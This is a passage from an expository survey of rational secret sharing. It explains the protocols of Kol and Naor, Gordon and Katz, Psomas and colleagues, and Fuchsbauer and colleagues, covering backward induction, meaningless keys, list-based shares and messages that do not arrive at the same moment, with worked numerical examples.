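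The same method works when there was never a dealer. Two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer can first compute shares of the answer, then repeat the exchange with those shares. This requires that each player would be willing to give her true input to an honest go-between, which isn't true for every function. If several players want the exclusive-or of their private bits, one of them can enter the wrong bit, flip the result to get the right answer, and leave the others with a false one.

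The third version, Lysyanskaya and Triandopoulos's *Rationality and Adversarial Behavior in Multi-Party Computation*, covers groups with both malicious and selfish players. Players attach to every message a zero-knowledge proof that they computed it correctly, so the others notice any deviation and stop. The computation produces shares of either 0 or the true result, with probability 1/2 each. A probability this high works because the paper assumes enough participants for the others to recover the result when one selfish player stays silent.

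### How much the cryptography protects

Some joint computations keep the inputs secret even from a player with unlimited computing power, but they need private channels between the players and work only against coalitions of fewer than half the players. Gordon and Katz argue that with such a computation, their protocol without a dealer is still an exact Nash equilibrium that survives iterated deletion.

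With two players, one player is half the group, so Abraham and colleagues use cryptography that a player could break with enough time or luck. They prove that, for any ε above 0, the players can use a protocol in which nobody gains more than ε by deviating from it. They remark that if ε is small, working out how to gain it may not be worth the effort.

### Testing one key per iteration

Kol and Naor think that these protocols still have a last iteration, although it is very far away. Their argument goes as follows:

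1. In iteration 1, the players exchange messages that depend on their original shares. Only cryptography hides the shares, so a player who stores the messages could find the right key by trying all of them.
2. Player 1 sends exactly the messages that the protocol prescribes, but in each iteration her computer also tests one key on the stored messages. Player 2 can't notice.
3. If there are K possible keys, she has found the right one by iteration K. She can then work out player 2's original share and compute the secret on her own.
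4. In iteration K she therefore has no reason to broadcast. She doesn't need player 2 any more, so his silence can't hurt her.
5. In iteration K−1, the only punishment for withholding her share is silence from iteration K onwards, which she no longer fears. So she withholds it there too. Player 2 can reason in the same way, and the argument continues back to iteration 1, as it does when a dealer announces a maximum number of iterations.

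Player 2 may also have been testing keys. In that case, both players have the secret by iteration K, and player 1 neither gains nor loses by quitting.

The argument depends on what counts as following a strategy. For Kol and Naor, a player follows a strategy if she sends the right messages, whatever else her computer does, and they want a protocol to be stable for every program that sends those messages. They point out that a player with limited computing power cannot always repeat a long calculation, so her stored results are part of what she knows.

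Longer keys in later iterations wouldn't help, because player 1 already has the messages from iteration 1. Replacing the joint computation with verifiable random functions, as Fuchsbauer and colleagues later did, doesn't solve the problem either, because a player can test keys against those too. The problem doesn't arise with joint computations that stay secure against a player with unlimited computing power.

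### Why an almost impossible iteration might matter

A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. At β = 1/4, the chance that a run lasts that many iterations is a decimal point followed by about 4 × 10³⁷ zeros. Player 1 is far more likely to find the key early by luck. She gets four tests in an average run, and finding the key raises her payoff from 1 to 3, so testing keys adds about 4 · 2/K, or 2 × 10⁻³⁸, to her expected payoff. This gain is too small to change her behaviour.

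Backward induction, however, never multiplies by the chance of getting to iteration K, because each step finds the best action for a player who is already in a given iteration. In the earlier example with a limit of 20 iterations, this turned a gain of about 0.008 from withholding in the last iteration into a gain of 0.5 from withholding in the first. Kol and Naor say that backward induction amplifies exponentially rare events in this way, and that if a protocol is unstable in such an event, it is unstable from the first round.

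### Keys that encrypt nothing

A protocol based on cryptography can avoid this weakness, even though any key can be found eventually. Kol and Naor do so by making sure that the messages before the real iteration contain no information about the shares, so even breaking all the cryptography in them reveals nothing about the shares.

They use an encryption scheme with two kinds of public key. A message encrypted under a meaningful key can be read with the matching private key. Under a meaningless key, every message produces the same distribution of encrypted texts, so no amount of computing can recover the message. A random key is meaningful with probability β. Anyone with the private key can easily tell which kind the public key is, but without the private key, no efficient method does noticeably better than guessing.

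One construction adapts a scheme by Goldwasser and Micali that relies on squares in modular arithmetic. The private key is a pair of primes, and the public key consists of their product N and a number x. To encrypt a bit, a player picks a random number y and sends y² modulo N if the bit is 0, or y²·x modulo N if it is 1. With the primes 7 and 11, N is 77, and the numbers 6 and 15 can serve as x:

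| Message and random number | x = 6 (meaningful) | x = 15 (meaningless) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, with y = 2 | 4, a square | 4, a square |
| 1, with y = 2 | 24, not a square | 60, a square |

When x is 6, which is not a square modulo 77, an encrypted 1 is never a square and an encrypted 0 always is. Someone who knows the primes can check for squares using the remainders after division by 7 and by 11, and so read the bit. When x is 15, every encrypted bit is a square, because 15 is itself a square (13² = 169 leaves 15 modulo 77). The 60 in the table could then be an encrypted 1 or a 0 encrypted with y = 26, and even someone who knows the primes can't tell which.

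Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long. The scheme's security rests on the assumption that no one without the primes can efficiently tell whether a suitably chosen x is a square.

### One iteration, step by step

In Kol and Naor's protocol, the dealer gives each player a share and a tag that proves it is genuine, and then leaves. The tag has to withstand unlimited computing power, which an ordinary digital signature can't. Suppose player 1 has the share 10 and the tag 4, and player 2 has two check numbers, 3 and 1. He accepts her share because 3·10 + 4 = 34, which equals 1 modulo 11 and so matches his second number. To get a different share accepted, she would have to guess his 3, and the dealer can make a correct guess as unlikely as he likes by using larger numbers.

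Each iteration has four steps:

1. The players run a joint computation that takes no input from them. It picks a random seed, derives a private and a public key from it, and publishes the public key. It gives each player one piece of the seed, and the players need all the pieces to rebuild the private key. It also publishes a commitment to each piece, which works like a sealed copy: it hides the piece but prevents its holder from changing it later.
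2. Each player encrypts her share and her authentication data under the public key and broadcasts the result. Player 1 encrypts the share 10, and player 2 encrypts the share 2.
3. The players enter their pieces of the seed into a second joint computation, which checks them against the commitments and rebuilds the private key. If the key is meaningful, it also decrypts the shares and checks the tags. The players learn only whether everything is in order.
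4. All the players broadcast their pieces of the seed at the same time, and each rebuilds the private key. If the key is meaningful, they decrypt the shares and compute the secret, 7. Otherwise they start the next iteration.

If any check fails, everyone stops for good.

Player 1 is tempted to cheat only in step 4. If she withholds her piece of the seed in a real iteration, she can still rebuild the private key from both pieces, decrypt player 2's share and learn the secret alone. In a fake iteration she gets nothing and loses his cooperation. She faces the same gamble as in the version with a dealer, with the same β, and a run takes about 1/β iterations on average. Encrypting a false share earlier wouldn't help her, because step 3 would expose it in a real iteration and nobody would read it in a fake one.

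Testing keys no longer helps her. The joint computations use seeds, so the shares enter only the encrypted messages of step 2, and in a fake iteration those messages contain no information about the shares. Even a player who has broken every key knows no more about the secret after a million fake iterations than she did at the start, which is why Kol and Naor call the protocol "clean-slate". If she goes silent in iteration 1 and spends the rest of her life decrypting its messages, she learns the secret only if that iteration was real, which has probability β. With the 2006 protocols, the messages from iteration 1 would always have been enough to learn the secret.

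The cryptography must still be secure within each iteration until the players reach step 4. Kol and Naor allow the players more computing time per iteration as the protocol goes on, so they lengthen the seeds by one bit each iteration. They also assume that the cryptography is secure against attackers with any amount of advance preparation, since a player who has run the protocol for a very long time may have stored useful results. Under these assumptions, following the protocol remains a computational equilibrium after any number of iterations, so there is no iteration from which backward induction can start.

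Kol and Naor extend the method to functions of private inputs, such as which of two millionaires is richer. Each iteration builds a new garbled circuit, a scrambled version of the calculation in which random strings stand for the 0s and 1s of the inputs. In step 2, the players encrypt the strings that stand for their inputs, because the real iteration would reveal the inputs if they encrypted those directly. In the real iteration, the strings give everyone the answer without revealing the inputs.

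### Should negligible chances count?

The protection requires two joint computations per iteration, and many cryptographers would consider it unnecessary. They routinely ignore events of negligible probability, because every cryptographic scheme fails if someone guesses the key. Lysyanskaya and Triandopoulos extend this to payoffs by assuming that a negligible difference in what the players learn makes only a negligible difference to their payoffs. They accept a protocol if no efficient departure from it gains more than a negligible amount.

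Their assumption fails if the payoffs are large enough, because even a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of winning 2²⁰⁰ has a large expected payoff. Psomas and colleagues therefore propose an equilibrium in which players ignore negligible events, whatever the payoffs. In a pseudo-Nash equilibrium, a player compares the average results she would see if she played many times, rather than expected payoffs.

Let κ be the security parameter, and let m be a number of plays that is polynomial in κ, such as κ⁴. Write Ū for the average payoff from following the protocol in m independent plays, and Ū′ for the average payoff from some departure in another m plays. The protocol is a pseudo-Nash equilibrium if, for every player and every efficient departure,

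Pr[Ū′ ≥ Ū] − Pr[Ū ≥ Ū′] < 1/κᶜ.

For every constant c, some polynomial number of plays must satisfy this condition once κ is large enough. In other words, departing from the protocol must not beat following it noticeably more often than the reverse.

If the dealer sets β too high, a player who withholds is more likely to come out ahead over many plays than in one. Suppose β is 0.4. Withholding then gives 3 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0, an average of 1.2, while following the protocol always gives 1. Withholding does better 40% of the time in a single play, about 62% of the time over ten plays, and about 91% of the time over 100.

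For a fixed game with bounded payoffs, Psomas and colleagues prove that the pseudo-Nash equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria. The two differ only when the game changes with the security parameter k. In one of their examples, a player chooses between a coin toss that pays 0 or 2 and a lottery that pays 2²ᵏ with probability 1/2ᵏ. At k = 40, the lottery pays about a trillion on average and the coin toss pays 1. But in a million plays, the chance of winning the lottery even once is about one in a million, so the coin toss almost always has the higher average over those plays.

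### Replacing ideal cryptography with real cryptography

Psomas and colleagues study games in which the players use an idealised cryptographic tool that nobody can break. Their main theorem is that if a strategy is a pseudo-Nash equilibrium in such a game, it remains one when the players replace the ideal tool with a real protocol that securely imitates it.

The proof relies on the standard definition of security. For anything a player can do against the real protocol, there is a counterpart in the ideal game, and no efficient test can tell the two apart. Playing a polynomial number of times and comparing average payoffs is an efficient test, so the two must have nearly equal average payoffs. If some departure from the original strategy did noticeably better against the real protocol, its counterpart would do noticeably better in the ideal game. This contradicts the assumption that the original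 strategy is an equilibrium there.

For secret sharing, this means that a designer could analyse the incentives assuming an honest dealer and then replace the dealer with a joint computation. The dealer in that analysis would have to stop whenever a player stops, since the joint computation can't prevent players from stopping. The theorem covers only players who deviate alone, not coalitions.

### A protocol that is allowed to end

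In an appendix, Psomas and colleagues apply their notion of pseudo-Nash equilibrium to Halpern and Teague's endless three-player protocol and to a version that stops after a fixed number of iterations, about κ. The payoff for learning the secret together is 2^κ. They prove that the stopped version is a pseudo-Nash equilibrium, although it is not even an approximate Nash equilibrium.

With κ = 1,000, the chance that a run lasts more than 1,000 iterations is (26/27)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the players would almost certainly see no difference between the two versions in a million plays. But stopping lowers each player's expected payoff by about 4 × 10²⁸⁴, because the payoff of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is so large.

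Psomas and colleagues see this as a point in favour of their notion. They find it odd that the endless protocol counts as an equilibrium and the stopped one does not, when the two differ only if an event of negligible probability occurs.

The earlier limit of 20 iterations fails the test. About 0.4% of runs reach it, so in 1,000 plays the probability that at least one run does is 0.985. A player who withholds only in that iteration then has a higher average payoff than one who never withholds. The stopped protocol passes because its limit rises with κ too fast for the growing number of plays to make reaching it likely. The same is true of the iteration in which a player has tested every possible key.

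### Where the two sides differ

Both sides agree on the probabilities and ignore some negligible events. Kol and Naor disregard the chance that a player guesses the current iteration's private key, which would make their protocol fail. But they require that, for every t, the gain from departing be negligible for a player already in iteration t. Psomas and colleagues measure the gain from the start of the game, so anything that happens only after an astronomically long run does not count.

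The two sides also limit computing power differently. Kol and Naor limit what a player can do in each iteration, so a player who reaches iteration K has had time to test every key. The more usual approach is to limit a player's total computing power. For the cryptographic version of their protocol, Gordon and Katz suggest assuming that every player can run for only a fixed number of steps, though they leave the details to later work. Players then can't test every key, and the last iteration is practically out of reach, but it still exists. If everyone knows that nobody can take more than a certain number of steps, the protocol has a known limit again, and backward induction could start from there.

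Whether an unreachable last iteration should worry the players depends on what they expect of each other. Suppose player 1 expects player 2 to speak in iteration 1, but thinks that with probability q he will be silent from iteration 2 onwards whatever she does. At β = 1/4, her expected payoff from withholding in iteration 1 is 0.75. If she speaks, she gets 1 if the iteration is real, and 1 with probability 1−q if it is fake, so her expected payoff is 1 − 0.75q. She should therefore withhold only if q is above 1/3.

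The chance of reaching iteration K is too small to justify so much doubt. Player 1 can follow the whole chain of reasoning without working through 10³⁸ steps, because one paragraph covers them all. But to doubt player 2 that much, he would have to think it fairly likely that she also accepts the reasoning and will act on it. She would then be giving up a nearly certain payoff of 1 because of an iteration they will almost certainly never reach.

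## Can it be done without any unproven cryptographic assumption?

Kol and Naor's protocol with meaningless keys has no last iteration, but it relies on unproven cryptographic assumptions. In *Games For Exchanging Information* (2008), Kol and Naor asked what the players can do without such assumptions. In their model, the dealer hands out shares and leaves, the players can only broadcast, and any of them may have unlimited computing power.

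Two players can recover the secret in equilibrium without any unproven cryptographic assumption if there is no limit on how long a share can be. If the shares come from a finite set, they can't, however long and however randomly they talk.

### A finite set of shares runs out

Suppose the dealer gives two players shares for three iterations in advance, and exactly one of the three is real. If the first two are fake, both players know that the third is real, and neither has a reason to speak in it. Kol and Naor call this a revelation point, a moment when someone may still not know the secret, but everyone who has followed the protocol is sure to know it after the next round, whatever their shares are. All the players can recognise a revelation point because every message is public.

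A cleverer protocol might try to hide this moment. The players could toss coins to decide when to reveal their shares, for example, and go on for as long as the coins require. Kol and Naor proved that this can't work. They say that a player knows the secret when her share and the messages so far fit only one value. For two players, the proof goes as follows:

1. Both players must learn the secret in the same round. If player 1 learned it first, she could carry on as if she held a different share, and with some probability player 2 would never get the right answer. She would gain by this, so the protocol would not be an equilibrium.
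2. Whether a round reveals the secret can't depend on the coins that the players toss in that round. Suppose that, with the same shares, messages a and b would reveal it, but a′ and b′ would not. The players choose their messages independently, so player 1 might send a′ while player 2 sends b. She would then learn the secret from b, and he would not learn it from a′, which step 1 excludes.
3. Pick any pair of shares that fits the messages so far, and follow the protocol to the last round before players with those shares could learn the secret. If the next round is certain to reveal it for every other possible pair too, this is a revelation point.
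4. Otherwise, the next round may leave the players without the secret. By step 2, this can't happen to players who hold the pair from step 3, so they can rule that pair out. They then go back to step 3 with fewer possibilities.

A two-out-of-two split modulo 11 has 121 possible pairs of shares, so the players can repeat these steps at most 121 times before reaching a revelation point. With more than two players, the argument changes one player's message at a time and assumes that players leave as soon as they know the secret.

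### What the result excludes

At a revelation point, player 1 will learn the secret from player 2's next message whatever she sends. She does better to send a message consistent with a different share, since this may mislead him. So when shares come from a finite set, no two-player protocol that always recovers the secret is a Nash equilibrium. The same is true of two-out-of-n protocols, because they must work when only two players take part.

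With larger thresholds, a Nash equilibrium may still exist, but not a strict one, in which any player who deviates ends up worse off. A player who falls silent at the revelation point still learns the secret from the others, so silence doesn't make her worse off. In a single exchange with spare shares, the revelation point is the start.

Unlike Halpern and Teague, Kol and Naor don't need to limit the protocol's length or use iterated deletion, and they don't assume signatures, indivisible shares or Shamir's scheme. Their result therefore also covers protocols with a random last round. An unpredictable ending needs a source of uncertainty, and a finite set of shares contains only a limited amount of uncertainty.

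The theorem doesn't apply to Gordon and Katz's protocol because the dealer adds new uncertainty in every iteration. The players can rule out possibilities for as long as they like without learning whether the current iteration is real. The theorem doesn't apply to Halpern and Teague's three-player protocol because the players send pieces of their bits privately, so nobody sees all the messages and there is no moment that everyone can recognise. Private channels don't help two players, since each already sees every message.

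The theorem also covers only exact equilibria. Kol and Naor left open whether bounded shares allow an approximate equilibrium that persists after any number of rounds. Their protocol with meaningless keys achieves such an equilibrium only for players with limited computing power.

### Two lists of different lengths

Kol and Naor's own solution puts all the uncertainty into the shares, which can be any length. Each of the two players gets a list of candidate secrets. The shorter list is identical to the beginning of the longer one, and neither player knows which list she has. In each iteration, each player broadcasts the next entry on her list, or stays silent if her list has ended. The first entry that only one player broadcasts is the secret.

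To make the lists, the dealer draws two numbers from the geometric distribution with parameter β. The first is the number of the real iteration, and the second is how many more entries the longer list has than the shorter one. Suppose he draws 4 and 2, and the secret is again 7, from the values 0 to 10. He fills a list of five entries with random values, puts the 7 in fourth place, and gives the list to a randomly chosen player, here player 2. Player 1 gets only the first three entries.

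| Iteration | Player 1's list | Player 2's list | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | Both broadcast 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | Both broadcast 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | Both broadcast 0 |
| 4 | ended | 7 | Only player 2 broadcasts, so 7 is the secret |
| 5 | ended | 5 | Never reached |

Player 1 wants to know whether one of her three entries is the secret. Suppose β is 0.1. She has the shorter list if the real iteration is number 4, which has probability 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.0729. She could instead have the longer list, with the secret as its first, second or third entry, and each of these three cases has probability 0.1² × 0.9² = 0.0081. So the first entry is the secret with probability 0.0081/0.0972, or 1/12. When player 2 broadcasts the 3 as well, she can rule that entry out, and the chance for the second entry is 1/11. If the second is also ruled out, the chance for the third is 1/10.

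With two players and equally likely secrets, the same calculation gives a chance of at most β for a list of any length. A player near the end of her list thinks she probably has the shorter one. A player with many entries left may be fairly sure she has the longer one, but then any of the remaining entries could be the secret. Withholding is therefore the same gamble as in the version with an active dealer.

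The extra entries after the secret are essential because, if the longer list always ended with the secret, a player who reached her last entry would think it was the secret with probability 10/19 (about 0.53), far above the 1/3 limit for the running payoffs. Drawing the number of extra entries geometrically also makes every position in a longer list equally likely to hold the secret, because the probability of each position depends only on the list's total length.

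### A bluff by the player with the shorter list

When player 1 reaches iteration 4, she knows it is real because her list has ended. If she stays silent, as the protocol requires, both players learn the secret. But she could broadcast an invented entry instead. If she picked 7, player 2 would take the entry for another fake and carry on, while she would know the secret. The bluff would work only one time in eleven, but she would lose nothing by trying, since player 2 broadcasts his 7 at the same moment whatever she does.

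To deter the bluff, Kol and Naor divide each iteration into a random number of stages, drawn from the same geometric distribution, and have the players broadcast only in the last stage. Each list includes the number of stages for every iteration it covers, so player 1 doesn't know how many stages iteration 4 has. If she broadcasts in its first stage and that stage isn't the last, player 2 hears a message when there should be silence. He stops before broadcasting and takes 7 as his answer, and she has to guess. Any given stage is the last with probability β, so bluffing also leaves her worse off on average.

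The dealer also attaches tags to the entries, like those player 2 checked earlier with two secret numbers, chosen so that a forgery succeeds with probability at most β. Tags alone would not be enough, because player 1 would attempt a forgery, however small the chance of success, if failing left her no worse off.

### Reading ahead in the list

Players can also look for patterns in their lists before the exchange begins. Suppose player 2's five entries were all 4. At β = 0.1, a list of five is the longer one with probability 0.5/1.4, or about 0.36, and in that case the secret would have to be 4. A guess of 4 would be right about 42% of the time, including the cases where he has the shorter list and the secret is 4 anyway. That guess would be worth 1.25 to him, so he would not take part in the exchange.

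To prevent this, the dealer adds a random number, called a mask, to each entry. If the fourth entry is 7 and its mask is 9, player 2's list shows 7 + 9 = 16, or 5 modulo 11. The dealer splits each mask between the players. In iteration 3 they broadcast their pieces of the mask for iteration 4, along with their third entries. So when player 2 broadcasts the 5 in iteration 4, player 1 can subtract 9 and get −4, which is 7 modulo 11. Neither player can read an entry before the previous iteration is over.

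### Larger groups and the guarantee

When there are more than two players, the dealer gives the shorter list to one of them at random and the longer list to everyone else. The player with the shorter list may be absent, and then nobody's list would end in the real iteration. The dealer therefore also splits a yes-or-no signal for each iteration, which the players can read only after they have broadcast. The shorter list is still necessary, because if all the lists were equally long, everyone would know the length of the game and stay silent in its last iteration.

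Kol and Naor proved that for every threshold from 2 to n, the scheme is a strict and everlasting equilibrium among strategies in which players leave once they know the secret. The proof requires only that players prefer learning the secret to not learning it. It holds whether or not they also want to keep the secret from the others.

As in the version with an active dealer, the probability of the most likely secret must be below β*, and β must be small enough. If c is the lowest β* among the players, p the probability of the most likely secret and z the number of possible secrets, it is enough that

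β < (c − p) / ((c − p) + 2zn + 1).

For two players, the running payoffs and eleven equally likely secrets, this gives a limit on β of about 0.0054. A run has 1/β iterations on average and each iteration has 1/β stages, so the expected running time is of the order of 1/β², or about 35,000 stages here.

The formula is much stricter than this example requires. With two players and equally likely secrets, a player who cheats at β = 0.1 gets the secret at most about 26% of the time, including by lucky forgeries and guesses, which is below the limit of 33%. An average run then has 100 stages.

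One reason for the stricter formula is that some secrets may be more likely than others, while the dealer fills the rest of the list with values that are all equally likely. Suppose 7 is the secret with probability 0.3. A player who finds a 7 in the last place of her list should then give it a 0.27 probability of being the secret, instead of 0.1. The dealer could remove this hint by drawing the fake entries with the same probabilities as the secret. The number of players also matters. In a group of ten, nine players have the longer list, so each of them has more reason to think that the secret is among her entries.

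### How much do unbounded shares cost?

The shares have no maximum length, but their expected length is finite. At β = 0.1, the shorter list has 9 entries on average and the longer one 19, and the longer list has more than 100 entries in about 3 in 10,000 cases. A real device has limited memory, so the dealer would have to cut the lists off somewhere. The shares would then come from a finite set, and the revelation point would return. Fewer than one run in a million gets past iteration 132, so whether this matters depends on how one resolves the earlier dispute about last iterations that players almost never reach.

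Fuchsbauer and colleagues see unbounded shares as a difficulty when players use secret sharing as one step in a larger joint computation, but not as a serious problem in themselves. They also consider the strict and everlasting equilibria that Kol and Naor defined in 2008 too conservative, because these notions rule out natural protocols that use cryptography. Their two-player scheme relies on cryptography and needs shares only slightly longer than the secret, whereas the expected length of a Kol–Naor share grows in proportion to 1/β.

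The list scheme also needs a dealer who knows the secret and prepares the lists. Two millionaires who want to compare their wealth have no such dealer, and their wealth comes from a finite set, so the impossibility result applies to them. In *Cryptography and Game Theory*, Kol and Naor say the scheme does not extend to joint computation, which is one reason they turned to meaningless keys.

The idea of lists with different lengths extends to large groups in which everyone's share is necessary. In the scheme of *Scalable Mechanisms for Rational Secret Sharing*, the players form a tree, change places at random in every round, and send private messages only to their neighbours. About half of them have shorter lists. For three or more players, this is an exact everlasting equilibrium without any cryptographic assumption, though not necessarily a strict one. The number of bits each player sends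 grows only logarithmically with the size of the group.

### Two players who compare their lists

The list scheme protects only against players who act alone. Suppose three players need all three shares, player 1 has the shorter list of three entries, and players 2 and 3 have the longer list of five. If players 1 and 2 compare the lengths of their lists, they know that the fourth entry is the secret. They can't read it yet because they lack player 3's piece of the mask. So they follow the protocol until the last stage of iteration 3 and then stay silent, while player 3 broadcasts that piece. They can now unmask the secret, 7, but player 3 can't, and they take none of the risk that a player who cheats alone would take.

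Two players with the longer list can also cheat, though with less certainty. If players 2 and 3 find that both their lists have five entries, they know the secret is among those five. By iteration 4 only two candidates are left, so iteration 4 is real with probability 1/2, above the limit of 1/3.

Zhang (2010), in *Unconditionally Secure Rational Secret Sharing in Standard Communication Networks*, proposed a scheme that needs no cryptographic assumption and resists coalitions of up to t−1 players. But it is only an approximate equilibrium, and the players are not certain to recover the secret. They are only guaranteed to reduce their uncertainty about it to less than one bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

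## What if messages do not arrive at the same moment?

Most of the protocols so far need all players to send their messages at the same moment. Ordinary networks don't guarantee this, and a player can hold back her message until the other messages arrive.

In the version with an active dealer, player 2 can wait for player 1's share and withhold his own only if player 1's share gives him the secret. Lowering β doesn't deter him, because he never withholds his share in a fake iteration and so is never penalized for it. Player 1 can foresee this and has no reason to send a share.

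The other protocols also fail when messages arrive at different times. In Halpern and Teague's three-player version, the last player to speak would already know whether the other two were revealing their shares. In Kol and Naor's protocol with meaningless keys, the last player to reveal a piece of the seed could first rebuild the private key and check whether it was meaningful.

Encrypting the messages doesn't solve the problem either. The players could exchange encrypted shares and then reveal the keys, but one of them would still reveal a key last. Kol and Naor note that cryptographers have worked hard to imitate simultaneous broadcast, but without considering selfish players.

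### Why two players can't repair it completely

Kol and Naor state that two players who speak in turn have no exact Nash equilibrium that always gives both of them the secret, even if their shares can be of any length. Each message adds only to what the listener knows, so one player must be the first to know the secret for certain. That player can then mislead the other by continuing as if holding a different share, as in the proof for finite sets of shares.

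This argument assumes the players have unlimited computing power, and it covers only two players. With three or more, the tree protocol in *Scalable Mechanisms for Rational Secret Sharing* achieves an exact equilibrium over private channels, without simultaneous messages. With two, the best possible protocol is one in which cheating gains a player very little.

### A random speaking order

Kol and Naor adapt their list scheme to players who speak in turn. In the earlier example, player 1's list has three entries, player 2's has five, and the secret is the fourth. If player 1 always speaks first, she is silent in iteration 4 because her list has ended. Player 2 then knows that his fourth entry is the secret, and he can already read it because the players exchanged the pieces of its mask in iteration 3. He leaves without telling player 1 that the secret is 7.

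To prevent this, the dealer picks a random speaking order for each iteration and gives the shorter list to whoever speaks last in the real iteration. So in iteration 4, player 2 has to broadcast the 7 before he learns that player 1 is silent. Each player knows the speaking order only for the iterations on their own list.

The speaking order gives the players a hint, though. Player 2 knows that if he has the longer list, he speaks first in the real iteration. At β = 0.1, when messages were simultaneous, a player who reached the last entry on his list thought it was the secret with probability 1/10. If he speaks first in that iteration, the probability is now 2/11, or about 0.18. With the running payoffs and no guessing, β therefore has to be below 1/5 instead of 1/3.

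Player 1 can still bluff in iteration 4 by broadcasting an invented entry, so that player 2 thinks the iteration is another fake. The random number of stages no longer deters her, because she hears the 7 before she has to act.

Only the tags on the entries still protect player 2. If player 1 forges a tag and it fails his check, he knows she is cheating and takes the 7. She loses nothing by trying, so a purely selfish player would always try. But if a forgery succeeds one time in a million, the bluff raises her expected payoff by only two millionths, and the dealer can reduce this further by using longer tags. The gain is this small even for a player who has already reached the real iteration, so the protocol remains an approximate equilibrium after any history. It relies on no unproven cryptographic assumption.

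Speaking in turn takes longer because the expected number of rounds grows with the number of players as well as with 1/β. Kol and Naor's *Cryptography and Game Theory* uses a different method, but Fuchsbauer and colleagues point out that it multiplies the number of rounds by a factor proportional to the number of possible secrets, which rules out secrets as long as a cryptographic key.

### A signal that comes one iteration late

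Fuchsbauer and colleagues change the protocol so that both players obtain the secret in the real iteration, but neither can recognize it until the next iteration, when it is too late to keep it from the other.

Their protocol uses verifiable random functions. The holder of a secret key can compute an output for any input, and these outputs look random to everyone else, even to someone who has seen the outputs for other inputs. The holder can also attach a proof to each output, which anyone with the matching public key can check. Only one output per input can pass this check, so a player can produce a fresh random-looking number in each iteration but can't lie about it.

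Each player has two functions, one for hiding the secret and one for the signal. Write F₁ and G₁ for player 1's functions and F₂ and G₂ for player 2's. The dealer does the following and then leaves:

1. He draws the number i* of the real iteration from the geometric distribution with parameter β.
2. He gives each player the secret keys of her own functions and the public keys of the other player's.
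3. He gives player 1 the secret plus F₂(i*), and player 2 the secret plus F₁(i*).
4. He gives player 1 the signal G₂(i*+1), and player 2 the signal G₁(i*+1).

So each player has the secret masked by a number that only the other player can compute, and she doesn't know which iteration that number belongs to. In iteration i, player 2 sends F₂(i) and G₂(i) with their proofs, and then player 1 sends F₁(i) and G₁(i) with theirs. Each player subtracts the other's F-value from her masked secret to get a candidate for the secret. When a G-value matches her signal, she knows the candidate from the previous iteration was right. If a message doesn't arrive or a proof is false, she stops and takes her latest candidate as her answer.

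Suppose the secret is 7 and the dealer draws i* = 3. The original protocol combines strings of bits with exclusive-or, but addition modulo 11 works in the same way. F₂(3) is 9, so player 1 gets 7 + 9 = 16, which is 5 modulo 11. F₁(3) is 6, so player 2 gets 7 + 6 = 13, which is 2 modulo 11. The signals are 961 for player 1 and 630 for player 2.

| Iteration | Player 2 sends | Player 1's candidate | Player 1 sends | Player 2's candidate |
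|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 512 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 10 and 223 | 2 − 10, or 3 |
| 2 | 8 and 387 | 5 − 8, or 8 | 4 and 748 | 2 − 4, or 9 |
| 3 (real) | 9 and 340 | 5 − 9, or 7 | 6 and 105 | 2 − 6, or 7 |
| 4 | 3 and 961 | Stops and answers 7 | 0 and 630 | Stops and answers 7 |

In iteration 3, player 1 has no reason to prefer the 7 to the earlier 4 or 8. All eleven values can be possible secrets, because the players no longer need invalid values to recognise a fake iteration. In a real protocol, signals are as long as a cryptographic key, so an accidental match is practically impossible.

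### What a player gains by quitting

Player 1 speaks second, so she is the one who might gain by quitting. If she quits in iteration 4, after seeing her signal, player 2 receives no message, so he takes his latest candidate and also answers 7. Both learn the secret, and she gets U, the same as if she had followed the protocol.

If she has not yet seen the signal, she can quit after hearing player 2's message and use her current candidate. With probability β, the iteration is the real one. In iteration 3, for example, she would have the 7 while player 2 fell back on the 9 from iteration 2, and she would get U+. With probability 1−β the iteration is fake, and she can only guess. Her expected payoff is then at most U_random, the value of a blind guess from the earlier calculation. Quitting leaves her worse off if

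U > β·U+ + (1−β)·U_random.

With the running payoffs and eleven equally likely secrets, U_random is 3/11, and the condition holds for β below 4/15, or about 0.267. At β = 1/4, quitting is worth about 0.95, while following the protocol is worth 1. Player 2 can't gain by quitting because he speaks first, so by the time he has a new candidate, player 1 already has hers from the same iteration.

The condition is the same as for simultaneous messages, and the delay adds one iteration. A run takes 1/β + 1 iterations on average, which is five at β = 1/4. At β = 0.1 the average is 11, compared with 100 stages for the list scheme with simultaneous broadcast.

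The shares are short because a key of fixed length can produce as many outputs as the players need. With a security parameter k, a share is longer than the secret by an amount proportional to k, whatever β is. As described, each share hides the secret only until someone breaks the functions. The dealer can restore Shamir's unconditional secrecy by masking each player's whole share with random bits and giving those bits to the other player. The players then exchange these bits before the first iteration.

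The players can use a trapdoor permutation instead of verifiable random functions. Anyone can compute this function, but only the holder of a secret key can reverse it. Each player starts from a public value and reverses the permutation a few more times in every iteration, deriving one random-looking bit from each reversal. The other player checks the result by applying the permutation to get back to the value she verified in the previous iteration, so checking does not take longer as the iterations go on.

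### Messages that can take any amount of time

Even when players take turns, they need a deadline after which they can conclude that a message isn't coming. Halpern and Teague assumed that every message takes exactly one round to arrive, and they believed that rational secret sharing was impossible without an upper limit on the delay. That belief was natural given their own protocol, which depends on each player deciding whether to speak before she hears the others.

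With the delayed signal, the order in which messages arrive within an iteration hardly matters. Fuchsbauer and colleagues adapt their protocol to networks that may delay messages for any length of time and deliver them out of order, as long as every message eventually arrives. When exactly t players take part, each moves to the next iteration once she has valid messages from the other t−1, and stops only if she receives an invalid one. A player who quits in a fake iteration leaves everyone waiting, including herself, so she faces the same gamble as before.

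The paper presents this as an answer to the question Halpern and Teague left open, and it does show that the conjecture was too pessimistic. But the paper has to extend the usual model. If player 1 sees her signal and never sends another message, player 2 holds the 7 without ever receiving his own signal. He can't tell whether her message is late or will never come. Whether he has learned the secret depends on whether his latest candidate counts as his answer.

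The protocol for groups also doesn't need a broadcast channel, since the players can send their messages individually. Fuchsbauer and colleagues warn that simulating broadcast with an ordinary protocol would not generally work, because selfish players would have to be willing to run that protocol too.

### Making the other player believe a false secret

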